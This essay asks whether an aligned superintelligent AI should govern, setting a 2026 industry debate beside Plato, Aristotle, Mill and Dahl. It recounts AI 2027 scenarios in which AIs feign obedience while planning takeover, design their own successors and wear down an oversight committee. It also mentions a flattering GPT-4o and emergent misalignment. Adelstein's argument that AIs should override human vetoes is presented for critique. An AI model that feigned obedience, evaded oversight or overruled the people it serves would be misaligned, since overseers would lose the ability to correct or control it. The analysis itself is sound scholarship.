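# Should an Aligned AI Govern Human Affairs? The Good Ruler Argument and the Limits of Oversight

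## What it would mean for AI to govern

AI rule means that artificial intelligence in practice makes the most important public decisions, such as what a state taxes and spends, which laws it passes and whether it goes to war. No country works this way today. Whether one should, if the AI were far abler than any human government and honestly served human ends, is a question for political philosophy as much as for AI policy. The ancient argument in favour is that when one candidate for office knows more, judges better and means well, it seems perverse to give the office to anyone else. One of the main doubts, also old, is the practical one that a ruler cannot see everything that happens in a country and the people cannot check everything the ruler does.

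### The dispute of November 2026

The question reached the news in November 2026, when companies that build AI quarreled over it. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees agree. She described their reasoning as an analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people ought to drive far less. Likewise, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical.

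Rival executives had already spoken against the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a *New York Times* conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also said that if curing cancer means people lose all voice in the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

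Many readers took these remarks as aimed at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On the day the Axios report appeared, he denied holding the view. In a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full, he called the suggestion absurd and said governance by AI was a terrible idea, open to the same objection as autocracy. He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and described his view on automating such tasks as mixed. Axios stood by its reporting. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the denial with Amodei's public record and found the two consistent. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which was not in Amodei's own words.

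The report and the denial can both be true, since Mills was mostly describing what some employees believe and Amodei was describing what he believes. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is also consistent with some of his older remarks that Mills collected, such as his comment in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn things over to AI. It is harder to reconcile with his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. He offered this as one possible future and did not recommend it, but deciding who gets what across a whole economy is governing. Amodei wrote that he saw no easy answers, and he did not say how large a task must be before doing it amounts to governing.

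Much of the talk in AI circles conflates the prediction that AI will govern with the recommendation that it should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, concentrates on the prediction in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on the company's website that gives his own views. He asks readers to picture a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens across an economy, people lose their primacy without anybody having voted on it. Ball opposes this outcome. In the lecture behind the essay, as The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports, he said that people in the industry share an intuition that it is inevitable, which is different from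 agreeing that it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting the same resignation in San Francisco, where an employee of a large AI laboratory said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other. Even if he is right about where things are heading, that is no reason to think an AI would rule well or have any right to rule.

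### What it means to grant that the AI is aligned

An aligned AI reliably pursues the aims its makers or the public intend it to pursue. A superintelligent AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring that a superintelligence substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. An AI can have either property without the other. *The Problem* predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction would follow. We can set that fear aside for the sake of argument by assuming the AI is aligned, and then ask what other objections there are to AI rule.

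Granting that an AI is fully aligned means granting both good conduct and shared goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, illustrates the difference in *Types of Handoff to AIs* with a nonprofit's board that is looking for a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board or scheme against its members, and he would go quietly if they fired him. The board might still be right to reject him, because his values or his appetite for risk differ from theirs and he would take the organisation somewhere they do not want it to go. Similarly, an AI might be honest and obedient while its long-term goals differ slightly from those of the people it serves.

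That is a large concession, but it leaves a lot undecided. One reader who replied to Kokotajlo listed three conditions necessary for a complete handover of decisions to go well. The AIs would have to be wise and competent, even at open-ended work whose results are extremely hard to check. They would have to be really trying to do what people want on that work, and they would have to not be seeking power for their own ends. Full alignment meets the second and third conditions. Superintelligence provides much of the ability that the first requires, but a brilliant ruler can still lack facts, and superintelligence doesn't settle whether an AI could get the facts it needs to run a country.

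The "or" in the definition also hides a political problem. An AI that faithfully serves the company that made it is aligned with its makers, but that may not reassure the public. Even if an AI is aligned, people may be unable to know it, and they have to decide whether to hand over power based on what they know.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman raise a further difficulty that would remain even if we had the proof. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who favours AI rule could fairly answer that control over a perfectly aligned ruler is not worth much, but this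 assumes that people's aims will stay the same, or that the AI will follow them when they change.

Alignment also does not give an AI legitimacy, which is the right to rule as distinct from the ability to rule well. In the same way, a surgeon's skill does not give them the right to operate on a patient who has refused.

### From advice to final decisions

AI could take part in government to different degrees. At one end, it advises by gathering evidence, forecasting the effects of a bill or looking for compromises, and people decide. Further along, the AI decides, but people can veto individual decisions. At the far end, its decisions are final. The blogger Scott Alexander has described five versions of a handover of power to AI. As Teslo reads him, he prefers the fifth and most complete, in which a godlike AI chooses its own direction and humanity's, provided people have first satisfied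 themselves that it is fully aligned.

The middle of the range is wide because people use vetoes so differently. Kokotajlo describes the differences by how much latitude the AI has. An AI has little latitude when it needs approval from people who hold firm opinions, think hard about each proposal and block whatever looks bad to them. If those people were opinionated and diligent enough, the AI would no longer be deciding anything. An AI has complete latitude when nobody can stop it, like an autonomous drone that fights with no human in the loop.

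Those who hold formal power may not be the ones who govern. Kokotajlo therefore introduces the term "decision-handoff" for letting AI decide, formally or in practice, so that what happens depends on the AI's judgment. He compares it to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law and he could overrule the vizier, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king.

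*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, gives a more modern case. In one of its two endings, an army of superintelligent AIs obeys a human Oversight Committee by July 2028. The AIs negotiate and implement a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever its members objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why they were wrong, and the members eventually agreed, so objecting had only caused delay. The committee still has all its powers, but by Kokotajlo's test the AIs govern.

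Even an AI that only gives advice could end up governing. Another reader proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for the case of a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings and analyses. That starts to look like handing over the decisions too. Anyone who wants to keep AI as an adviser has to say what would stop it from becoming the one who actually governs.

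### Handing over trust

Kokotajlo's other term, trust-handoff, means putting AI in a position where it could seize control if it chose, and trusting it not to. His small example is a programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase. The model could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice, but it probably did not. His large example comes from *AI 2027*, where by September 2027 thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 are running in a company's data centres. Agent-4 is better than any human at programming and hacking, has helped to build the security of its own network, and is now designing its successor. If it is not loyal, the company has no good way of stopping it.

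Trust can pass to AI well before decisions do. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the AIs take over, politicians and executives go on arguing and issuing orders for months after the point of no return, and the AIs go on obeying, because obedience is part of their plan. The reverse is harder to picture. It would take AIs that make all the important decisions while other AIs and human monitors watch them so closely that they could not seize power if they tried. Kokotajlo allows that this is possible in principle. (He also expects the people in charge of AI programmes to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.)

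The sharpest criticism in the replies was that nobody can say where trust-handoff begins. Kokotajlo had written that humanity might ideally avoid it forever, through some scheme in which AIs monitor one another. But his example of its mildest form was many AIs from different companies all monitoring each other, which sounds like the same scheme. The critic asked whether such a scheme avoids trust-handoff or is a form of it. He also pointed out that human society has many arrangements that fit the definition. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the board spends little time watching them. Workers as a whole could expropriate shareholders if they acted together. Few people would call either case a handoff of trust. If the line is this vague, one person can vow never to hand off trust while another calls it inevitable, without the two disagreeing about anything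 that will happen.

Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He liked the comparison with workers, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and asked for better terms, but he did not accept that the concept was untestable. The criticism does seem to show that trust-handoff can't be treated as an event with a date. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AIs can be more or less able to seize power, which Kokotajlo had called a spectrum from the start. Decision-handoff also comes in degrees, but asking whose mind an outsider should study is a workable test for it. The critic suggested dropping the talk of trust and asking how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether power is held by one AI or by many that compete.

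### Oversight and its limits

Oversight means checking decisions, before or after they take effect, with the power to correct them. A newspaper that exposes a bad decision but cannot change it is not an overseer in this sense, though it may be very useful to one. A monarch who has the power to reject bills but signs them all without reading them is not an overseer either.

Oversight bandwidth is the number of decisions an overseer can check to a given depth in a given time. A committee that needs a full working day to examine one decision properly can examine about 250 a year. It could examine 2,000 by spending an hour on each, but it would miss more errors. Hiring staff would let it cover more decisions, but the gain shrinks once the committee has to check the staff's work.

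In any government, the ruler has too little attention to watch the whole country and its officials, and so may not learn which harvest has failed or which tax collector is stealing. The people, or those who act for them, also have too little attention to watch the ruler. AI would change the ruler's job far more directly than the people's. Like Agent-4, an AI ruler could run as thousands of copies, each able to read reports and audit accounts. Citizens would have about as much time to read and object as before, while the number of decisions to check might rise steeply.

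Something like this is already visible inside AI companies. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. People may still check that code, and software is different from law, but when people write so little of the product themselves, they have to control it mainly by directing and checking the work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand what is happening in finance, politics or science. If he is right, people will be unable to monitor an AI that governs them, however well it monitors them. Evidence that an AI could closely monitor a country therefore doesn't establish that people there could oversee the AI.

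People who accept all of these definitions still fall into roughly three camps. Some would hand over the most important public decisions to an AI once it is aligned and plainly more capable than human governments, and would normally treat its judgment as final. Others would keep self-government and use AI as an adviser, with citizens and their representatives still making those decisions however good the advice becomes. A third group would delegate within limits, giving AI legal authority over defined kinds of decisions while people keep the power to veto them and to recall (take back) that authority.

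## The classic argument for a wise and good ruler

People who would hand the most important public decisions to an aligned AI rely on an argument that is about 2,400 years old. In outline, it runs:

1. Governing is a skill, as medicine and navigation are, and some have more of it than others.
2. One candidate has far more of it than anybody else.
3. That candidate is also good, and would use the skill for the benefit of the governed.
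4. Therefore that candidate should make the public decisions.

The comparison with self-driving cars that some Anthropic employees reportedly draw has the same shape.

The argument is missing a premise that connects skill at deciding with legitimacy. Henwood (1979), in *Of Philosophers, Kings and Technocrats*, reconstructs the reasoning beneath Plato's *Republic* in much the same way. In this reconstruction, moral knowledge exists and qualifies a person to rule, so those who have it are entitled to rule. The step from "qualified" to "entitled" needs further support, since many people are qualified to be finance minister without being entitled to the job.

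A defender of rule by the wise can fill the gap by adding the premise that authority over a decision belongs to whoever will decide it best for the people it affects. Most people accept something like this in an emergency. Philosophers have since mostly argued about whether it also holds for a whole state, and whether anyone has ever been capable and good enough to qualify.

### Plato's pilot

Plato's best-known illustration of the argument, in the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in the 1930s), is a ship whose master stands for the people of Athens. The shipmaster is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, sees poorly, and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they all insist that steering can't be taught. They pester the shipmaster to let them steer, kill rivals who get the helm first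 or throw them overboard, drug the shipmaster, and feast on the ship's stores. They praise whoever is cleverest at getting control from the shipmaster as a great navigator, and they call the real pilot, who studies the seasons, the stars and the winds, a useless star-gazer.

Plato argues that winning power and using it well are different skills, and that people who know nothing about governing will reward the first. This is still a fair complaint about elections. He also thinks it unnatural for a ship's pilot to beg the sailors to obey him. Just as sick people go to the doctor's door, he says, people who need governing should go to the door of someone who knows how to govern.

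But the comparison leaves out the choice of destination. A pilot knows how to reach a harbour, and somebody else usually decides which one. Nobody on Plato's ship asks where it should go, so governing well seems to require only steering well. Plato would reply that his philosophers know what is good, and therefore also know the right destination. That makes the claim to superior skill much more demanding than it first appeared, because the ruler must be an expert in ends as well as means.

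He also saw that talent can be dangerous. Shortly after the ship analogy, he says that the more vigorous a seed is, the worse it turns out in the wrong soil, and that the most gifted souls become worse than others under a bad education. A weak nature, he adds, never does anything great, whether good or evil. This is a good reason to treat the ruler's ability and goodness as separate premises, since goodness matters more when the ruler is more able.

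Plato made the argument most forcefully in a later dialogue, the *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925). Its main speaker, an unnamed Stranger, treats kingship as a science and argues that few people could master it. A city of a thousand men would not produce even fifty first-rate draughts players, he says, so it would certainly not produce fifty kings. He concludes that the right kind of rule, if it exists anywhere, lies with one or two people or a very few.

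Knowledge is then the only thing that counts. A doctor who cuts and burns us is still a doctor, whether or not we agreed to it or he followed written rules, provided the treatment does us good. The Stranger argues that a ruler with real knowledge may likewise govern willing or unwilling subjects, with or without laws, and may even kill or banish citizens for the good of the state. His young listener accepts nearly all of this, but finds it hard to accept government without laws. A modern reader is more likely to object to the lack of consent, which even doctors now normally need.

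### Why Plato settled for law

The Stranger answers the young man that no simple rule can be right for everyone at all times, because people and situations differ and human life is always changing. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has thought of something better.

Cities need laws anyway, because no ruler could "sit beside each person all his life" and tell him exactly what to do. Athletic trainers similarly set the same exercises for a whole class because they cannot work out what suits each body. A wise ruler who could guide each person individually would never bind himself with written laws. Laws resemble the instructions a doctor writes for his patients before he leaves on a long journey. If he came home early and found that they needed something different, it would be ridiculous to hold him to the old instructions.

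This argument for written rules depends on attention being scarce, since the rules substitute for a ruler who cannot be everywhere. It looks quite different if the ruler is an AI running as thousands of copies. Whether the AI could sit beside each person would then depend on computing power and on whether people wanted it there.

But Plato also has the Stranger imagine a city that has lost patience with its doctors and sea captains, because the doctors take bribes to kill their patients and the captains maroon their passengers. An assembly votes on how to treat diseases and steer ships, and inscribes the rules on tablets. Officers chosen by lot apply the rules for a year and then stand trial for how they did it. Anyone who breaks the rules by looking into medicine or navigation for himself risks death for corrupting the young, as Socrates did. The two speakers agree that such arts would perish.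 Yet the Stranger thinks it would be even worse if an officer with no knowledge ignored the rules out of greed or to do someone a favour, because the rules at least come from long experience.

Free judgment is therefore better than law if the ruler has knowledge, and worse if he doesn't. It is hard to tell which kind of ruler he is, because a tyrant claims, just as a true king does, that he must do what is best whatever the law says. People doubt that anyone could be worthy of such power, and expect whoever gets it to abuse them. The Stranger says they would welcome the true king if he came. But no king is born visibly superior in body and mind, like the ruler of a beehive, so people have to come together and write laws.

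Plato's *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926) raises a deeper problem than recognising the right person to rule. Its main speaker, an Athenian, tells a story about the age of the god Cronos, who knew that any human with unaccountable control of all human affairs would fill up with pride and injustice. Cronos therefore put spirits, who were nobler than humans, in charge of the cities. The Athenian compares this to how we treat animals, since we rule the herds ourselves and do not set oxen over oxen or goats over goats. The spirits governed with ease, and people lived in peace.

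This story is the closest parallel to AI rule in these texts, because its rulers are not human, are better than humans, and are described as benevolent. The comparison with herds is less comforting than the Athenian intends, since people keep sheep for wool and meat. He says that cities ruled by mortals have no rest from evils. But he thinks people can come nearest to the age of Cronos by obeying their reason, the immortal part of themselves, and calling what it arranges law, rather than by looking for such spirits. He wants magistrates to be servants of the law, and expects ruin wherever the law is weaker than the officials.

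Plato gives his reasoning later in the dialogue, in the preamble to a law on wounding. He argues that people struggle to see that the public interest should come first. Even a man who fully grasps this will not stick to it once he has absolute power and answers to no one, because his mortal nature will push him to seek pleasure, avoid pain and take more than his share. If someone were ever born, by divine grace, with a nature fit for such power, he would need no laws over him, since no law is mightier than knowledge. But such a nature exists nowhere, "except in small degree", so people must choose the second best, law, which can set out the general principle but cannot provide for every case.

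Plato rejects absolute rule because of a defect in human nature, and he says outright that a being without it should be free of the law. Read literally, his argument would endorse absolute rule by an incorruptible AI. But people would still face the problem from the *Statesman* of how to know that an AI really was incorruptible.

### Aristotle's god among men

Aristotle, Plato's student, considers the same kind of ruler in the third book of the *Politics*. He imagines one person with so much virtue and political ability that everyone else's combined does not compare. Such a person would be like a god among men, and Aristotle thinks it would be silly to make laws for him, because laws are for people who are roughly equal. Greek democracies used ostracism to banish citizens who were too powerful for a time. Aristotle sees some justice in that, and notes that a chorus master also leaves out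 a singer who is louder and better than all the others. But he thinks nobody would say that a city should exile a man for outstanding goodness. The citizens cannot rule over him either, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. Aristotle concludes that the only course left is for everyone to obey him gladly, as a king for life.

Aristotle sets a very high standard for a sole ruler. Being the best person in the city is not enough, because he thinks that people who are individually unremarkable may judge better together than an expert does alone, just as a feast to which many guests contribute is better than one that a single person provides. A crowd is also harder to corrupt, as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one, and decent people are unlikely to all lose their temper at once. Users also know things that makers do not, so a householder judges a house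 better than its builder, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

Political scientists still disagree about how well the many judge. In *The Power of the Multitude*, Bagg describes critics who cite extensive evidence against the political competence of ordinary citizens, and defenders who rely largely on analogies and formal results. The feast is another analogy and does little to counter that evidence. The point about the householder is stronger, because he learns about the house by living in it and doesn't need to be clever to do so.

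Aristotle also reports a good reply to Plato's doctor analogy. Doctors seldom have any reason to treat a patient badly, whereas officials do many things out of spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather follow the treatment in a medical book.

Aristotle's last worry is about workload. One man cannot easily oversee many things, so a king has to appoint subordinates, and kings already use other people as their eyes, ears, hands and feet. Aristotle asks what difference it makes whether these people were there all along or the king picked them. The king will choose friends, friendship implies equality, and a king who thinks his friends fit to govern has partly admitted that his equals should share in government. A royalist could answer that a king can dismiss the people he appoints, which keeps the final say in one place. That seems right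 to me about formal authority, but a king who depends on his subordinates for information is not really ruling alone.

### Mill's all-seeing despot

John Stuart Mill met the argument in Victorian Britain as a common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot, meaning an absolute ruler who is both able and well-meaning. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he thought this a pernicious mistake. He granted, for the sake of argument, everything its supporters hoped for, including good laws, fair courts, light taxes and the best people in every important post. But to achieve all this, he argued, the ruler would have to be "not merely a good monarch, but an all-seeing one".

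Suppose first that the despot supervises everything himself. He needs correct and fairly detailed information, at all times, about every branch of the administration in every district, and he has to give each of them enough attention to be useful. In a hypothetical country with 20 government departments, each with an office in all 100 districts, he would have 2,000 offices to watch. Even if he spent all 16 of his waking hours on the job, he would have less than 30 seconds a day for each one.

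He could delegate instead, but Mill noticed that this takes two sorts of people. The despot must find many honest and able officials who can do the work under supervision, and a few people of exceptional character and talent whom he can trust to work without supervision and to supervise the others. If the despot in the example found 100 such supervisors and gave each of them twenty offices, he would have nearly ten minutes a day for each supervisor. That would be a great improvement, but he would depend on his judgment of people, because he would know about the offices only through the supervisors he chose. If one of them were lazy or crooked, he might never hear what went wrong in that supervisor's twenty offices.

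Even a perfectly good and very clever king would face the same shortage of hours and the same trouble choosing deputies, so the argument still matters once we grant that an AI is aligned.

Mill then sets this objection aside. He doubts that a good despot would even agree to take on such a task, except as a refuge from intolerable evils (he accepts temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies). But he says his case doesn't depend on the point, and writes, "Suppose the difficulty vanquished." His main concern is that people with no voice in their own affairs would become passive. He risked little by conceding the difficulty, because no king could have found enough time for the task. An AI is the first candidate for which anyone could seriously claim that the difficulty had gone away, so the assumption Mill granted for the sake of argument now has to be argued for.

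Mill also considers a despot who holds most of his power in reserve. This ruler allows a free press, lets towns run their own affairs and perhaps consults elected councils, but he keeps the final say on taxes and laws. Sooner or later the majority will disagree with him. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king, different from a minister only in that nobody can remove him. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or live with a permanent quarrel that Mill expects him to lose. A superintelligent ruler might not lose it. An AI that deferred to the public at every disagreement would likewise be an adviser or a minister, so the claim that the best judge should decide only has force if that judge sometimes overrules everyone else.

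### Dahl's three requirements

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of government guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. It means rule by those who supposedly know best and do not answer to the ruled. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) describes it as the major rival to democratic ideas and states its case fairly. The guardians he describes agree that everyone's good counts equally, and claim only to know better than most people how to achieve it. They point out that we already trust pilots and surgeons with our lives.

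Dahl had earlier tested the idea on the case he considered most favourable to it, nuclear weapons, where decisions are about as complex and consequential as they can be. In a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), he argued that a guardian needs moral knowledge, technical knowledge (which he called instrumental) and virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue the public good. A person can have any one of these without the others. He returned to the subject in two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* (1989).

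Moral knowledge matters because nuclear strategy raises many questions that physics cannot settle, such as whether a country may threaten a war that it would be monstrous to fight, or what purpose retaliation would serve once the enemy's missiles are in the air. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear strategists were especially good at such questions, and suspected that their specialty might even dull their moral sense. Ordinary policy also requires moral judgments, because good ends conflict and resources are limited. Preserving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and the young may have to pay for the pensions of the old. Evidence can inform these choices, but it can't settle how much of one good to give up for another.

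Dahl was unimpressed by real experts even on technical matters. American planners put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder, as critics relying on common sense had warned. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. Specialists learn one subject in depth and necessarily neglect others, and Dahl thought no single science contained everything a ruler needs. He proposed testing anyone who claimed to have such a science by having them set out their policies in a dozen fields for experts in each field to examine.

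A superintelligent AI would pass that test almost by definition, but passing it would leave some questions open, as another of Dahl's examples shows. In this example, which he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, an unusual flu is going to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people choose the certain option, then switch when the experimenters describe the same choice in different words. Sophisticated people do this as often as naive ones. A machine could at least be consistent, but more knowledge would not settle which programme is right, because that depends on how much risk to take with other people's lives.

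As for virtue, Dahl quoted Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and thought that the authoritarian governments of his century, many of which claimed to be the true guardians of the common good, had confirmed it. He also concluded from this history that such power leads people to distort the information they give rulers, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify guardians, train them, or remove the ones who turn out badly.

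Dahl also distinguished delegating control from giving it up. You may follow your doctor's advice every time and still be the one who decides whether to have the treatment. He liked to say that experts should be "on tap, not on top". People who accept guardianship give up their authority permanently, unless they take it back by revolution. Unlike someone hiring an accountant, they also give up control over decisions that the state enforces with prison or worse.

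Some critics think Dahl underrates the differences between people. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies that governing takes virtues and skills that are bound to be more developed in some people than in others, and so questions the moral case for universal suffrage. The premise is surely true, but Dahl can accept it. He denies only that any adults are so clearly better qualified that they should have complete and final authority. Ordinary differences in talent do not refute that, but the difference between a superintelligent AI and a human cabinet would be much larger.

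### Which objections a machine might escape

Many of these objections depend on human limits and would not apply to every possible ruler. The clearest case is Mill's point about the twenty-four-hour day, since enough copies of an AI could read every report from all 2,000 offices in the example. The AI could also use copies of itself as deputies instead of having to pick honest strangers, though a flaw in one copy would probably be in all of them. Copying also weakens Plato's reason for relying on general laws and Dahl's complaint about narrow specialists. The worry about corruption, at least as Plato describes it, also rests on human nature, because he has in mind creatures that chase pleasure and avoid pain. We have assumed that an aligned AI has no such selfish motives, but being a machine does not guarantee this. An AI could acquire bad motives in training, as a gifted child might from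 a bad upbringing.

Aristotle worried about kings who leave the throne to their sons. Succession is a problem for AI rulers too, because developers replace their models often and someone has to choose or design the next one. If the AI ruler does it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, Dahl's question about guardians who pick their own successors applies again.

More time would also not make an AI all-seeing. Mill's despot needed correct information as well as the hours to read it. An official who has stolen the money for a new bridge has as much reason to lie to an AI as to a king, and no number of copies of the AI can read a fact that nobody has recorded. Dahl's point about distorted information also still applies, because it concerns the people around the ruler, who would still be human.

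Other objections apply even if the ruler is not human. A public split over the miners and the wilderness gives an aligned AI no single aim to pursue. The AI might find a better compromise than any parliament would, but someone would still have to decide that its compromises are binding. If the AI decides this itself, it faces Mill's dilemma whenever most people object. Greater skill also does not by itself entitle a qualified ruler to govern.

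A superintelligent AI would only partly solve Plato's problem of recognising the true ruler. Plato thought people had to fall back on law because nobody is born recognisable as a king. The AI would stand out at once, and it could demonstrate its ability by curing diseases or passing whatever test Dahl's experts set. But an equally able tyrant could do the same, so these feats wouldn't show that the AI was good.

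## The case for handing over to AI

A ruler needs aims, and Dahl's examples of the wilderness and the flu suggest that knowledge alone will not supply them. For about twenty years, people who want a powerful AI to take charge have mostly answered that the AI should also work out the right aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the kind of AI that might carry it out a "sovereign", which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals in the world. He distinguished it from an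 "oracle", which answers questions, and a "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next. Bostrom also considered telling a sovereign to do whatever is morally right and relying on its intellect to find out what that is. He saw that this might go badly for us if morality demanded sacrifices we would not want to make.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a much more direct case for AI rule. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. He makes two independent claims. The first is that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The second is that these AIs should be "reflective", meaning they weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. He would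 direct them to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values.

This makes it less clear what "aligned" means. One reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a different morality, and whether discovering that we are wrong would make it misaligned. The answer has to be that people intend the AI to follow good moral arguments wherever they lead. But many people don't intend this, and an AI that did it against their wishes would be aligned with its makers at most.

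### Virtue, competence and speed

In his argument from virtue, Adelstein says that evolution shaped people without regard for morality, while developers can deliberately aim for moral qualities. He therefore sees no comparable limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could become. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He writes that Claude is not coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

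This is weak evidence about governing. A chatbot that gives a sensible answer about immigration has not had to get an immigration law past donors, rivals and a finance ministry. Niceness can also be a fault. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought and a founder of the effective altruism movement, recalled a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that would praise the insight of users who thought the FBI was talking to them through the television. He worries that milder forms of flattery, such as reinforcing someone's political biases, will remain after companies have removed the worst.

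Deliberate design is also less precise than Adelstein suggests. MacAskill mentioned experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it unexpectedly also began to praise Hitler and say it wanted humanity dead. If we grant that an AI is aligned, we can set such accidents aside, but somebody still has to choose its virtues. According to MacAskill, a few people at each leading company are mainly responsible for that choice.

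The argument from competence is stronger. Adelstein expects a world with superintelligence to face decisions whose difficulty has little to do with morality, such as how to share out resources in space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop small groups from using new technology to threaten whole civilisations. As with Plato's pilot, the case for handing over control rests on skill. A superintelligent AI's judgment on such matters should usually be better than ours, as long as it has the facts.

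Even a wise human ruler might now think too slowly, a problem Plato and Mill did not have to worry about. Adelstein expects very fast technological progress to force many important decisions in a short time. Some threats might require a response before any human could decide on one.

But the pace of progress is partly a matter of choice. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists ways to slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. One is to keep human decisions essential to the research, so that progress has to wait for people. Adelstein treats that same slowness as a reason to take people out of the process. MacAskill admits that a country that slows down may lose its lead to a rival, though he thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to avoid an economy that doubles every six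 months. Adelstein's argument is stronger if the two countries cannot agree to slow down, but even then it applies to some decisions much more than others. A country may need to stop a cyberattack within seconds, but it can usually spend a year on pension reform.

### The argument from past moral error

Adelstein quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name any society other than our own that did not discriminate systematically, start needless wars or routinely torture prisoners. Adelstein thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society to avoid serious moral error. His main candidate for a present error is our neglect of the suffering of wild animals, who make up nearly all sentient beings and count for nothing in most decisions. Most people have never thought about the question. He fears that we will likewise neglect digital minds, meaning computer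 systems that have experiences and can suffer.

This also gives him a reason to think that advice from AI would not be enough. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it, and he expects voters to treat an AI's unwelcome moral advice the same way. They would correct the errors they didn't much mind correcting and keep the ones they were most attached to, so the AI's most important recommendations would be the most likely to fail. He compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The argument is a serious objection to using AI only as an adviser, because a democracy can ignore excellent advice.

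The historical record is a good reason to be humble about our own morality, but it is a reason to hand over power only if the AI would do better. AIs learn about morality largely from what those same error-prone societies wrote. Adelstein would reply that a superintelligent AI could correct our mistakes through reflection. In the replies that Forethought printed below the essay, one reader noticed that this assumes philosophical reflection is the best route to moral progress. Progress has also come from people putting pressure on the powerful. Enslaved people rebelled and testified, workers went on strike, and women without the vote campaigned for it. If such pressure is a large part of how societies improve, a society with a ruler nobody can pressure loses something that intelligence may not replace.

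Some people might also dislike what the AI discovers. Someone who loves forests, for example, may not care about whatever turns out to be objectively good. Adelstein replies by imagining a person about to drink from a glass they don't know is poisoned. They would not want to drink it if they knew more, so they already have a reason not to. Likewise, he argues, we have reason to pursue what we would care about if we were wiser.

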